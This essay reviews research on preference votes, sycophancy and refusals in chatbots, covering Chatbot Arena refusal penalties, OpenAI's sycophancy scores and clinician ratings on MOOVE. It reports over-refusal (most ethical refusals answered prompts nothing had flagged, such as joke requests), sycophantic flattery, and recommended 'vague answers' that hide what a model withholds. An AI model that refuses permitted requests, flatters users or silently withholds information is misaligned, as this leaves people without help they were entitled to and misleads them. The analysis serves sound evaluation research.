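OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report released with the model three months after the withdrawal, has a separate section on sycophancy. OpenAI scored the model's answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. On a fixed set of test conversations, GPT-4o scored 0.145, the main GPT-5 model 0.052 and its slower reasoning version 0.040, with lower scores meaning less sycophancy. In a random sample of answers from early A/B tests, OpenAI found sycophancy 69% less often in the main GPT-5 model than in GPT-4o for free users, and 75% less often for paying users.

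The second measurement fixes a fault in the April process, because OpenAI now checked A/B answers for sycophancy as well as asking whether users liked them. But training and testing still relied on similar measures, as they had with thumbs ratings. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a post on LessWrong, praises the reduction in obvious flattery but raises the concern that penalising it will eventually teach models a subtler kind that users don't notice. A lower score is good evidence that the model avoids the behaviour the scoring covers, but an independent test is more informative about behaviour it doesn't cover.

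One such test is ELEPHANT, a benchmark by Cheng and other researchers that measures emotional validation, indirect advice, acceptance of the user's framing and approval of wrongdoing. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues report in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (2026) that GPT-5 remained substantially sycophantic on it. This need not contradict OpenAI's figures, since a model can improve a great deal and still be sycophantic. GPT-5 may also have improved mostly on the kinds of sycophancy that OpenAI measured, which the system card's section on sycophancy does not define.

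Ye and colleagues show that measurements of sycophancy depend heavily on how it is defined. Google's Gemini ranks as the most sycophantic model tested on the benchmark SycEval, which checks whether a model gives in when a user disputes a fact, but as the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT. Of the 70 papers Ye and colleagues reviewed, 44 examined explicit agreement with a user's factual or logical errors, while only one examined subtle deference to a user's supposed ability or status. About 94% of the 106 experts they surveyed agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, but the experts disagreed over whether softened criticism or a reassuring tone counts as sycophancy. A developer could therefore report a low score on one test for a model that still tells people what they want to hear in ways the test doesn't measure.

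OpenAI has since added tests for related problems. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced test conversations about emotional reliance and mental health, graded by language models. More than 170 mental health experts helped with the wider effort to improve ChatGPT's answers. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), emotional reliance is one of six test categories for users under 18, and Astra scored better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six. These tests apply written standards and do not depend on whether a teenager liked the answer. They cover only part of the problem from April 2025, because a model can discourage dependence on itself and still tell users they were right in a quarrel. OpenAI deliberately chose difficult conversations and cautions that the scores do not estimate how often failures occur in ordinary use.

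## How people rate refusals, and what they answer when asked about safety

A model can raise its rating with flattery that harms the user. It can also lose votes for a refusal that prevents harm, because the person who made the request is the one voting. Votes on refusals could show how much safe behaviour lowers a model's leaderboard rating, if we could tell correct refusals from mistaken ones.

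### The penalty for refusing on Chatbot Arena

Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 Chatbot Arena battles in which the user sent one prompt and then voted. He divided refusals by the reason the model gave. In an ethical refusal, the model cites law, morality or safety, as when it declines to explain how to hack a computer. A refusal is technical if the model cites its limits, for example that it can't look up today's gold price. Pasch calls an answer a disclaimer if the model raises such a concern but still attempts the task.

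He labelled 3,500 answers by hand and used most of them to train a classifier, which matched his labels on 88% of the answers he had held back. The classifier then labelled the whole dataset:

| Type of answer | Number | Win | Loss | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 87,054 | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1,235 | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5,730 | 30% | 39% | 31% |
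| Technical refusal | 3,202 | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Ethical refusal | 2,655 | 8% | 51% | 41% |

When the other model gave a normal answer, technical refusals won 13% of the time, ethical refusals 4%, and ethical disclaimers 27%. The table makes ethical disclaimers look as popular as normal answers because it also counts their wins against refusals.

Pasch took his hand-labelled sample from battles containing phrases such as "I'm sorry", so the classifier's 88% accuracy may not hold for normal answers. If it mistook 1% of normal answers for ethical refusals, those mistakes would make up about a third of the answers it labelled as ethical refusals. But normal answers win more often than refusals, so these mistakes would make the penalty for ethical refusals look smaller than it is.

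One standard deviation of extra length raised an ethical refusal's chance of winning by 9 percentage points, perhaps because longer refusals give reasons or suggest alternatives.

If a tie counts as half a win, ethical refusals score 28.5% and normal answers 51.5%. A model that refuses one prompt in twenty on ethical grounds, and otherwise matches its rival, would score about 48.9% overall, which lowers its rating by 7 or 8 points. The loss is small, but it could move a model down several places where the ranking is crowded.

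Refusals may also affect which models people choose. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, used Arena data to estimate how people pick a model when it might refuse them. Proprietary models gave better answers but refused more, which let weaker open-source models compete for users with risky prompts. A developer whose model refused less could win some of those users back, whether or not the refusals were justified.

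People may even prefer a false answer to none. In the experiment in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), participants were most satisfied with genuine answers, less satisfied with hallucinations and least satisfied with refusals. They apparently noticed something wrong with the hallucinations, since they rated them below genuine answers. Where refusals were rare, adding an explanation raised average satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91.

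### Unnecessary refusals and correct ones

Arena records a vote against a refusal in the same way whether or not the model was right to refuse. If a user asks for a joke about their boss, the model refuses, and the user votes for the other model, the vote is good evidence that the refusal was a mistake. If the user asks for an email that will trick pensioners out of their bank details, the same vote counts against the model for doing the right thing.

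Pasch tried to separate such cases with OpenAI's Moderation API, a program that flags text about subjects such as hate, violence and illegal activity. On flagged prompts, ethical refusals won 11% of battles and lost 43%. On the others, they won 7% and lost 55%. He concludes that users accept a refusal more readily when the request is clearly inappropriate. About 70% of the ethical refusals were responses to prompts that the program had not flagged, including requests for light-hearted jokes and for help cheating in video games, so many of these refusals were probably unnecessary.

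Another possible cause of the difference between flagged and unflagged prompts is that the other model is also more likely to refuse a clearly dangerous prompt, and voters who see two refusals often call a tie. Ties rose from 38% on unflagged prompts to 45% on flagged ones, and to 51% on prompts about illegal activity. Pasch's comparison does not adjust for what the other model did, so voters may be less forgiving of correct refusals than his figures suggest.

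Even taken at face value, the figures give a developer little reason to refuse the right requests. Suppose two models each refuse 100 prompts in 1,000 and win half the votes on the rest. The careful model refuses 90 flagged prompts and 10 unflagged ones, and the clumsy model does the reverse. When a tie counts as half a win, refusals score 33.5% on flagged prompts and 26% on unflagged ones. The careful model loses about 12 rating points through its refusals, and the clumsy one loses about 16. A model that answered every prompt and won half its votes would lose none.

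To interpret these votes, a researcher would need labels that Arena does not collect from voters. Someone other than the voter would have to decide, using a written policy, whether a model should refuse the prompt. The researcher would also need to know whether each model refused, answered partly or answered fully. With these labels, each vote between a refusal and a full answer has a clear meaning:

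| Outcome of the vote | The model should have answered | The model should have refused |
|---|---|---|
| The refusal loses | The voter penalises an unnecessary refusal | The voter penalises a correct refusal |
| The refusal wins | The voter rewards an unnecessary refusal | The voter rewards a correct refusal |

Another label would record whether the full answer contained anything harmful, because a model can agree to write malware and then produce code that doesn't work. Some prompts would still be hard to label. For example, a question about how a poison acts could come from a novelist or from someone planning to poison a person, and labelers can rarely tell which from the log.

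*WildReward* (2026), a project that trains reward models on users' reactions in real chats, uses a language model to label exchanges as answers, refusals of harmful requests or refusals of safe requests. These labels allow a comparison of how users react to justified and unjustified refusals, but they don't show how users react when a model complies with a harmful request, because all answers get the same label.

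### An experiment with assigned motives

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) dealt with the problem of unknown motives by giving each of 480 people in the United States eight requests to a chatbot, along with a reason for making each one. Someone asking for classic jokes, for example, might be compiling a coffee-table book or looking for material to offend people with. The participant then saw one of five responses: a flat refusal, a refusal with reasons, an offer of something safer, a vague answer that left out the useful details, or a full answer.

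Participants preferred full answers whether their assigned motive was good or bad, and the motive had a negligible effect on their ratings. Those assigned a malicious motive reacted more negatively to a correct refusal than those assigned a benign motive did to an unnecessary one. If real users behave this way, they will penalise correct refusals at least as much as mistaken ones when they vote.

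That assumption is doubtful, because the participants were only playing a part. People told to imagine a malicious purpose may simply have followed the helpfulness question and rated how well the chatbot served that purpose. Zheng and colleagues also phrased every request neutrally and screened the responses to remove harmful content. For example, a full answer to a request for jokes was a list of classic jokes, even when the user's imagined purpose was malicious. The experiment is therefore better evidence about borderline requests than about requests for, say, bomb-making instructions, which people might be less happy to receive.

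Among the alternatives to a full answer, participants liked the vague answer best. It reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal, and Zheng and colleagues recommend it as a way to combine safety with a good user experience. But they define it as a response that seems cooperative, is deliberately vague or incomplete, and never says it is a refusal. A user with an honest need may not realise that the model has held something back. The preference for vague answers could therefore reward a mild form of deception. A model could avoid this by giving the same general information and saying what it has left out, but the experiment did not test this.

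### Whether users stay after a refusal

Companies also watch whether people keep using a model, and refusals affect this too. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, estimated the effect from chat logs covering 15 models. Because language models write with some randomness, a model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers the same or nearly the same prompt. This let him compare users who received a refusal with similar users who didn't. He measured whether the user sent another message after the first response.

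Kireyev obtained 13 precise estimates, each for one model on one set of conversations. In seven of them, a refusal reduced the chance that the user would send another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. Comparing users who were refused with everyone else would have exaggerated this effect for several models, because people who send risky prompts tend to leave sooner whatever the model does. For Koala-13B, an early open model, the gap was 21 points before adjusting for this and 3 points after.

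The adjusted estimate still doesn't show whether a refusal was correct, and users who stay may not be satisfied. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on a set of risky conversations, refusals seemed to increase the chance of another message, though the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect. Kireyev found that 78% of the non-empty messages people sent after these refusals repeated or escalated the refused request. An engagement metric would count these users as retained even if they were trying to get round a safeguard.

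### Language-model judges are more lenient

Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, gave the same Arena battles to two language models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3 70B, and asked them to choose the better answer or call it a tie. GPT-4o picked the ethical refusal 31% of the time and Llama 27%, while users picked it 8% of the time.

The almost fourfold difference exaggerates how much the judges and users disagreed, because the judges declared far fewer ties. GPT-4o ruled against ethical refusals in 50% of battles, practically the same as the users' 51%. It mostly turned ties into wins. Counting a tie as half a win gives a fairer comparison:

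| Score with ties as half a win | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 51.5% | 50.5% | 51.5% |
| Technical refusal | 35.5% | 34.0% | 28.5% |
| Ethical refusal | 28.5% | 40.5% | 34.5% |

By this measure the judges were still more lenient than users towards ethical refusals, by 12 points for GPT-4o and 6 for Llama. Neither was more lenient towards technical refusals, and Llama was harsher, so a general preference for short or polite refusals can't explain the difference. Pasch also adjusted for length and for how closely the answer matched the prompt. In that analysis, an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 32 percentage points with users, 12 with GPT-4o and 23 with Llama.

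Pasch calls this a "moderation bias" and suspects that safety training led the judges to rate refusals favorably. That is plausible, but he did not compare judges with and without such training. The apologetic wording common in ethical refusals may also influence the judges, a weakness that some safety judges share.

"Bias" here means only a departure from what users prefer, and Pasch deliberately takes no position on whether users or GPT-4o were right. GPT-4o was the better judge of safety if most of the refusals were correct, but it was rewarding models for being unhelpful if most were unnecessary. The second possibility is a serious one because 70% of the refused prompts were unflagged. A developer who replaced human votes with GPT-4o's verdicts would lower the penalty for both correct and unnecessary refusals.

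The reward models that Zheng and colleagues tested also disagreed with one another. Several gave their highest score to a flat refusal when the request came with a malicious motive. Two others scored full answers highest on a set of harmful-sounding questions, whatever the motive. So a developer's choice of reward model could determine whether training makes a chatbot refuse more or less.

### Asking about safety directly

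When an overall vote mixes safety with everything else, researchers can ask about safety separately. Zheng and colleagues asked participants how appropriately the chatbot had handled the ethics of each request. The answers depended on how the chatbot had responded, even after the analysis accounted for the motive behind the request. Participants thus seem to have judged the ethics partly by what the chatbot did, so their answers are weaker evidence of whether it did the right thing.

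Prolific, a company that recruits paid participants for research, asked about safety on a much larger scale in its HUMAINE study. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) reports that 23,404 people in the United Kingdom and the United States compared 28 models. Prolific recruited by age, ethnicity and political affiliation, and weighted the results to match census data, which makes the sample more representative than Arena's volunteers. Each participant chose a topic and sent at least three messages, which went to two anonymous models at once.

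Participants then named the better model, or declared a tie, on five questions:

- task performance and reasoning
- communication style
- how smoothly the conversation went
- trust, ethics and safety
- the overall winner

People compared responses roughly 24,000 times, and called a tie in 10% of comparisons on the overall question and 65% on trust, ethics and safety. That left about 21,600 comparisons with an overall winner, but only about 8,400 with a winner on trust, ethics and safety.

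HUMAINE turns these answers into a ranking with an extended Bradley-Terry model that allows for ties:

P(tie) = ν / (e^η + e^−η + ν)

Here η is the gap between the two models on that question, and ν (the Greek letter nu) describes how readily people declare a tie on it. If two models are equally good, η is zero and the chance of a tie is ν / (2 + ν). A 65% tie rate between equal models requires a ν of about 3.7, and a 10% rate a ν of about 0.22.

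If one model is better by η = 0.5, it wins 67% of comparisons on the overall question, loses 24% and ties 9%. On trust, ethics and safety, the same gap gives 28% wins, 10% losses and 62% ties. The statistical model can therefore rank chatbots on safety even when most comparisons are ties. But ν only describes how often people declared a tie, and they may have done so for at least three reasons.

Petrova and colleagues mention that the models may have been equally safe. This is believable for conversations about sport or cooking, which made up 16% of the total, but equally safe models could still all be unsafe.

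The conversations may also have contained no evidence about safety. Nearly three quarters were requests for information, and few people who can choose any topic will test whether a chatbot helps with a crime. Petrova and colleagues favour this explanation. They recommend showing people how models handle sensitive subjects and high-stakes advice, so that people can compare the models on safety.

Finally, one model may have been less safe without the participant noticing. About 13% of the conversations, or some 3,000, concerned health. A layperson may not spot a wrong claim about a drug interaction, a serious error that a clinician scoring the answers for safety might catch. Specialised scenarios would not solve this problem if the participants lacked the knowledge to judge the answers.

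Prolific released the data, so other researchers could test these explanations. If a lack of evidence caused the ties, ties should be less common in conversations about health than in those about sport. If they are just as common, doctors could review a sample of the tied answers. Participants would have missed a difference in safety if the doctors found one answer clearly more dangerous, but finding no difference would suggest that the models were equally safe.

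The participants who did choose a winner may have been influenced by their general impression of the model, as Hosking and colleagues found when people marked specific errors. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first on all five questions, which fits this effect but could also mean that it was the best model in every respect. Some participants evidently did more than repeat their overall verdict, because Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked 2nd for smooth conversation but 12th for trust, ethics and safety. That 12th place is hard to interpret as a safety result, because the question also covered reliability and transparency. A participant might have marked a model down for sounding evasive.

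### When groups disagree about safety

An average rating also hides disagreement between groups of people. To address this, researchers released DICES in 2023, a dataset in which large and diverse groups of people rated the safety of 1,340 chatbot conversations. The ratings cover harm, bias, misinformation, political content and violations of safety policy, according to *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024). *DICES Dataset* (2023) reports over 2.5 million ratings, or about 1,900 per conversation, which is enough to compare how different groups rate the same conversation.

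Suppose a chatbot's joke targets a group that makes up a quarter of the raters. In that group, 80% call the joke unsafe, compared with 20% of the other raters. Overall, 35% call it unsafe, so a majority vote labels it safe.

HUMAINE offers newer evidence of group differences, though mostly about preference. A model's overall rank shifted by 2.8 places on average between age groups, compared with 1.5 for political affiliation and 1.3 for ethnicity. Magistral Medium ranked 1st among Americans aged 18 to 34 and 5th among those aged 55 and over. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) describes a larger release of the data, which contains 174,000 votes on 33 models and each voter's age, country, ethnicity and politics. But people may disagree about which chatbot they like and still agree about which answers are dangerous, so HUMAINE can't replace a dataset like DICES.

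Whether disagreement among raters should change a safety score depends on why they disagree. Raters may disagree about whether a joke about religion is offensive because they have different values. Facts alone can't settle this, so the developer has to decide whose objections count and how much. Raters may also disagree about whether two medicines are safe to take together because some of them are wrong. A pharmacist's answer should then replace the average rating, even if most raters in every group disagree with it.

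Ratings alone don't show why raters disagree. *DICES Dataset* says more work is needed to separate sincere differences in belief from rater error, poor task design and low-quality items. Researchers could show raters reliable evidence and ask them again. If they then agree, the dispute was mostly about facts, but if they still disagree along group lines, it was probably about values. Asking some raters the same question twice without giving them new information would also help, because any changes in their answers are noise.

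### Rating helpfulness and harmlessness separately

Developers have also tried to separate safety from preference when they collect training data. For a 2022 paper on the tradeoff between helpfulness and harmlessness, Anthropic collected two sets of comparisons. In one, crowdworkers asked a model for help and picked the more helpful of two answers. In the other, they tried to provoke harmful behaviour and picked the more harmful answer. For BeaverTails, a 2023 dataset, annotators compared answers to the same question twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

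Rating the same answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness helps with the ambiguity in Pasch's data. Suppose one model refuses a request and another answers it in full. If raters find the full answer more helpful and just as harmless, the refusal was probably unnecessary. If they find it more helpful but clearly harmful, the refusal was probably correct. A single preference vote could go against the refusal in both cases, so it wouldn't distinguish between them.

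Separate ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness also let a developer choose the tradeoff between them openly, for example by training a model to be as helpful as possible while keeping harm below a fixed limit. With one overall rating, the tradeoff depends on how much each rater cared about safety. But a developer can't train on harmlessness alone, because a model could score well by refusing everything, just as a model that makes no claims never loses on Arena's factuality score.

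Separate ratings don't help when raters can't recognise the harm, for example when an answer recommends the wrong treatment in a calm and sympathetic tone.

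## Clinicians who rated the same answers for preference and for safety

A doctor should recognise a wrong treatment more often than a layperson does, so clinicians' votes might be better evidence of safety than those of Arena's visitors. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, tested this with data from MOOVE, an online platform where clinicians both vote on AI answers and score them for safety. The researchers work at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne. More than 736 clinicians from over 28 countries cast 26,804 votes between pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them. They also gave more than 376,000 scores on criteria such as harmlessness, accuracy and clinical reasoning, using this scale:

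| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| +2 | Strong |
| +1 | Generally good, with minor issues |
| 0 | Mixed, or adequate only in some contexts |
| −1 | Notable issues that could mislead, or a key constraint missing |
| −2 | Dangerous or materially misleading |

Elhassan and colleagues count a score of −1 or −2 as a failure. They focus on harmlessness, which means avoiding dangerous recommendations, and accuracy, which includes agreement with current clinical guidelines. Both answers in a pair can fail, and a vote between them would not show this.

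The data support the claim that votes are weak evidence of how often a model gives an unsafe answer. They give weaker support to the broader claim suggested by the title, that clinicians tend to prefer answers that are no safer than the alternative.

### How often a vote contradicts the safety scores

For each pair and each criterion, the researchers subtract the rejected answer's score from the chosen answer's score:

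Δ = score of the chosen answer − score of the rejected answer

The safety contradiction rate (SCR) is the share of pairs in which Δ is negative, so the clinician voted for the answer they had scored lower. The safety non-informativeness rate (SNIR) is the share in which Δ is negative or zero.

Suppose a clinician compares two answers about antibiotics in pregnancy and votes for answer A. The clinician gives both answers +1 for harmlessness, but for accuracy gives A +2 and B 0. On harmlessness, Δ is 0, so the pair counts toward the SNIR but not the SCR. On accuracy, Δ is +2, so the pair counts toward neither rate. If the clinician had given A a 0 for harmlessness, Δ would be −1 and the pair would count toward both harmlessness rates.

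On harmlessness, Elhassan and colleagues report an SCR of 4.0% and an SNIR of 46.0%. Subtracting one from the other gives the share of ties:

| Criterion | Chosen answer scored higher | Equal scores | Chosen answer scored lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |
| Uncertainty management | 54.7% | 41.3% | 4.0% |
| Clinical reasoning | 58.5% | 39.1% | 2.4% |

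The paper emphasises the SNIR and concludes that 39% to 46% of votes carry "no positive safety signal" on a given criterion, but most of these votes are ties. If both answers score +2 for harmlessness, the clinician has no safety reason to prefer either one, and choosing the clearer answer does no harm. Because 42.0% of votes were ties on harmlessness, the SNIR for that criterion could not fall below 42.0% even if every other vote went to the safer answer. If clinicians had ignored harmlessness, they would have picked the less safe answer in about half of the remaining 58%, and the SNIR would have been about 71%. The actual figure of 46.0% is much closer to the 42.0% minimum than to 71%.

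When clinicians on MOOVE scored the two answers differently on harmlessness, they preferred the one they rated safer 93% of the time (54.0 out of 58.0). When they scored the answers differently on accuracy, they preferred the one they rated more accurate 97% of the time. The invented example in the first section assumed that raters who saw an error would still prefer the false answer 10% of the time. That was roughly right for these clinicians, who preferred the answer they considered less safe about 7% of the time.

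The 93% figure probably makes votes look like better evidence of safety than they are, because the same clinician gave the vote and the scores. Liking an answer may raise all its scores, as with Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers. A clinician who misses a dangerous error may also vote for the answer and give it +2 for harmlessness, in which case the vote and the score would agree. Finding such cases requires safety scores from a different clinician, but clinicians on MOOVE agreed only moderately with one another on harmlessness and less on accuracy.

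The analysis also covers only 5,168 votes, about 19% of the total, because the others lacked some of the required scores or features. In 19.8% of the votes covered, the chosen answer had no advantage on any safety criterion. This share is probably the more useful measure of how often something other than safety decided the vote, though it too includes pairs of equally good answers.

### Surface features and safety as predictors of the vote

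Elhassan and colleagues also tried to predict each vote from the differences between the two answers. They fitted one regression with the scores for accuracy and harmlessness, another with length, clarity and completeness, and a third with signs that an answer refused or escalated the case. To compare the regressions they used McFadden's pseudo-R²:

R² = 1 − ℓ / ℓ0

Here ℓ is the logarithm of the probability that the regression gives to all the actual votes, and ℓ0 is the same quantity for a coin toss. A regression no better than a coin toss scores 0, and one that predicts every vote with certainty scores 1. We can convert the result into the probability that the regression typically gives to the answer the clinician chose, which is 0.5 raised to the power 1 − R²:

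| Features in the regression | Pseudo-R² | Typical probability of the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal and escalation | 0.0002 | 50% |
| Accuracy and harmlessness | 0.551 | 73% |
| Length, clarity and completeness | 0.588 | 75% |
| All of the above | 0.731 | 83% |

The paper concludes that surface features influence votes slightly more than safety does, but it gives no margin of error for the difference. The two sets of features overlap a lot. Their separate values add up to 1.139, but their combined value is only 0.731, so about 0.41 is common to both. Surface features add about 0.18 to what the safety scores predict, and the safety scores add about 0.14 to what surface features predict. Clear and complete answers evidently tend to be accurate and harmless too.

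The clinician who voted also scored clarity and completeness, whereas a program can count length. Calling completeness a surface feature is also questionable in medicine. An answer about chest pain that doesn't recommend an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, is incomplete and could be fatal. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) found that omissions made up more than 80% of severe errors in AI advice on medical cases. If completeness counted as a safety criterion, safety might well rank above the remaining surface features.

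Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *MedArena* that style made little difference to clinicians' ranking of models. They collected 1,571 votes from 357 clinicians, who asked their own questions. When they applied a version of Arena's style control, the new scores correlated at 0.96 with the old ones, although the leading model fell to third. Bold text and lists had a statistically significant effect on votes. Preferred answers were about 15% longer, but length had no clear effect once the analysis included the other features. Only 153 votes came with a written reason, of which about a third praised depth or detail and about a fifth concerned accuracy. "Depth and detail" is as ambiguous as completeness, since a clinician might mean either extra words or a diagnosis that the other answer missed. Because MedArena did not collect safety scores, we can't tell which they meant.

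The researchers' program found refusals in only about 1.5% of answers when it grouped them by question length. Refusals this rare can't explain many votes, even if clinicians penalize each one as heavily as Arena's voters do, so the near-zero result for refusals does not show that clinicians tolerate them.

### Failure rates that votes do not reveal

The more convincing evidence against votes comes from failure rates. The preference score in this table comes from a Bradley-Terry model, and the failure rates are the share of scores at −1 or below:

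| Rank by votes | Model | Preference score | Harmlessness failures | Accuracy failures | Also judged on ECG images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-OSS 120B | 0.82 | 18.0% | 18.4% | No |
| 2 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.73 | 7.2% | 5.1% | No |
| 3 | DeepSeek-Chat | 0.41 | 5.0% | 3.3% | No |
| 4 | GPT-5 | 0.33 | 14.5% | 12.3% | No |
| 5 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.23 | 14.9% | 26.3% | Yes |
| 6 | Pixtral Large | 0.15 | 15.7% | 30.9% | Yes |
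| 7 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.02 | 15.6% | 37.5% | Yes |
| 8 | MedGemma 27B | 0.01 | 9.2% | 6.3% | No |
| 9 | Qwen-VL Max | −0.08 | 17.7% | 42.0% | Yes |
| 10 | Llama 3.3 70B Meditron | −0.25 | 14.8% | 0.0% | No |
| 11 | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.53 | 6.8% | 0.0% | No |
| 12 | GPT-4o | −0.70 | 15.7% | 35.4% | Yes |

OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B came first in the votes, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash came second. The error bars on their preference scores overlap, and the gap between the scores corresponds to GPT-OSS winning about 52% of votes against Gemini. Yet GPT-OSS failed on harmlessness two and a half times as often as Gemini, which a hospital could not have learned from the votes alone.

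Average safety scores are not much better at revealing failures. GPT-OSS averaged 0.82 for harmlessness and Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 0.92, a difference that looks trivial on a scale from −2 to +2. Many excellent answers can offset many dangerous ones, so the average stays about the same.

Failure rates also varied by subject. Clinicians marked 89.9% of answers on ECG cases as failures on accuracy, harmlessness or both, compared with 3.6% in reproductive health. General surgery had no failures, but with only 41 answers the true rate could be as high as 7%. A single ranking doesn't show these differences, which a cardiologist needs to know about before using one of these models to read an ECG.

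Comparing the models' failure rates is risky, though, because the models handled different cases. Each specialty chose models that suited its own work, and only some models can read images. Suppose that model X fails on 5% of written cases and 40% of ECGs, while model Y fails on 10% of written cases and handles no ECGs. If ECGs make up 30% of X's cases, X fails 15.5% of the time overall. X then looks more dangerous than Y, although it is safer on written cases, the only kind they both handled. Neither GPT-OSS nor Gemini 2.5 Flash handled ECGs, so images can't explain the gap between their failure rates, but a different mix of written cases might explain some of it.

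This also helps explain why the overall ranking is weak evidence of failure rates, even though clinicians usually voted for the answer they considered safer. A vote compares two answers to the same question, whereas a model's failure rate depends on which questions it received.

### Figures that disagree within the paper

Several of the paper's statements do not match its tables. According to the text, some of the most preferred models have negative average scores for harmlessness and accuracy. In the results table, all 12 harmlessness averages are positive. The only negative accuracy average is −0.09, for Qwen-VL Max, which came ninth in the votes.

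A more important discrepancy involves the rank correlation between preference and harmlessness failures, which a figure in the paper gives as −0.64. If the calculation used rank numbers, where 1 is the most preferred model, more popular models fail more often. If it used preference scores, they fail less often, which contradicts the paper's thesis. The caption does not make clear which measure the calculation used.

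Neither version matches the table above. The rank correlation recalculated from its 12 rows is about 0.06 between rank number and harmlessness failures and about 0.08 for accuracy failures, both practically zero. The paper describes 13 models, but the one missing from the table can't account for the difference, because even if it were the most popular model and failed most often, the correlation for harmlessness would only fall to about −0.16. With so few models, a correlation of 0.06 is also compatible with anything from about −0.5 to +0.6, so the table can't rule out a moderate relationship in either direction.

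The failure rates are also inconsistent. Elhassan and colleagues combine all the models, split the cases by length, and report harmlessness failures of 22.0% for shorter cases and 36.9% for longer ones. But no model in the table failed more than 18.0% of the time, and a combined rate can't exceed the highest individual rate. The two analyses must therefore use different sets of ratings, unless the thirteenth model failed extremely often.

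The paper also claims that preference and safety remain negatively associated when the data are split by length. Its table shows correlations only for the split by answer length, and their signs are mixed. Among shorter answers, preference had a correlation of 0.62 with accuracy and 0.25 with harmlessness, so the more popular models tended to be safer. Among longer answers, the correlations were 0.01 and −0.14.

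An earlier version, *I Can't Believe It's Not Safer*, reached the same general conclusion with 18,685 votes from 736 clinicians. The later paper reports 43% more votes from about the same number of clinicians, so its agreement with the earlier one is not an independent replication.

These discrepancies matter most for the claim that popular models are less safe, because it depends on comparing models, and it has little support here. The claim that votes don't reveal failure rates is better supported, because it needs only a few models with similar popularity and very different failure rates. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.5 Flash are one such pair, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and MedGemma are another. The second pair have nearly equal preference scores, but their harmlessness failure rates are 15.6% and 9.2%.

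### A ranking adjusted for the safety scores

Elhassan and colleagues propose a safety-adjusted ranking. If a clinician voted for answer A but gave B a higher score for harmlessness or accuracy, the researchers change the vote to B. They then refit the Bradley-Terry model. Several of the more conservative models move up, and some persuasive but clinically weaker ones move down.

This ranking can't show whether votes and safety diverge, because the researchers used the safety scores to build it. It will follow those scores more closely whether or not they are right. A fair test would be to build the ranking with data from half of the clinicians and measure how well it predicts the failures that the other half find on the same cases.

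The rule flips only about 4% to 6% of votes. In the pairs with complete scores, clinicians preferred the answer with the lower harmlessness score 4.0% of the time and the answer with the lower accuracy score 2.1% of the time. Such a small correction can still change a ranking if many models are close together. The rule leaves all other votes unchanged, including those in which both answers were equally dangerous.

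Applied literally, the rule also reverses the clinician's vote whenever one answer scores higher on harmlessness and the other on accuracy. Suppose A is more harmless and B is more accurate. If the clinician votes for A, the rule gives the win to B because B is more accurate. If the clinician votes for B, the rule gives the win to A because A is more harmless. Clinical expertise should help with this choice between an inaccuracy and a risk, but the rule overrides it. The rule also treats a difference between +2 and +1 the same as one between +2 and −2. Publishing each model's failure rate on a common set of cases, which the paper also partly recommends, would be simpler and more informative.

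### What expertise adds

Elhassan and colleagues repeated their regressions within six groups of clinicians and found that surface features explained more of the vote than safety did in every group. Surface features accounted for between 54% (internal medicine) and 66% (urology) of what the two explained together. They infer that expertise does not protect people from being swayed by fluent answers. But MOOVE has no lay raters for comparison, so clinicians may still notice many errors that the public would miss. Testing this would require clinicians and lay people to vote on the same answers, and independent specialists to check those answers.

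In a smaller study, *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, physicians rated 100 responses to real clinical questions, and their satisfaction did not correlate with the accuracy or relevance of the cited literature. This gives some reason to doubt that preference ratings are good evidence of safety, but the study did not assess whether the advice itself was accurate or safe, and 100 responses are too few to rule out a weak correlation.

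Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *CounselBench*, compared liking with safety more directly. They took 100 questions from an online counselling forum and collected answers from three models and from human therapists. Five mental health professionals rated each answer without knowing who had written it, and the same five rated all four answers to a question. Every model therefore faced the same cases and the same judges, which is a clear advantage over MOOVE. The results for the three models were:

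| Average expert rating | GPT-4 | Llama 3.3 | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality (1 to 5) | 3.28 | 4.29 | 3.26 |
| Factual consistency (1 to 4) | 3.53 | 3.70 | 3.52 |
| Toxicity (1 to 5, lower is better) | 1.78 | 1.36 | 1.64 |
| Flagged for unauthorised medical advice | 7% | 14% | 8% |

The experts preferred Llama by a wide margin, but they flagged it about twice as often for advice that only a licensed professional should give. Llama did best on the other two safety measures, so the experts' preference agreed with two of the three. GPT-4 declined to answer about a third of the questions and suggested seeing a professional, which probably helped it avoid flags and may also have lowered its quality rating.

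Some flags were for recommending therapy techniques, which may break a professional rule without hurting anyone. The study also covered only three models, too few to establish a general relationship. It still suggests that the answers experts like best can carry a particular risk more often, and it is better evidence for this than MOOVE's ranking.

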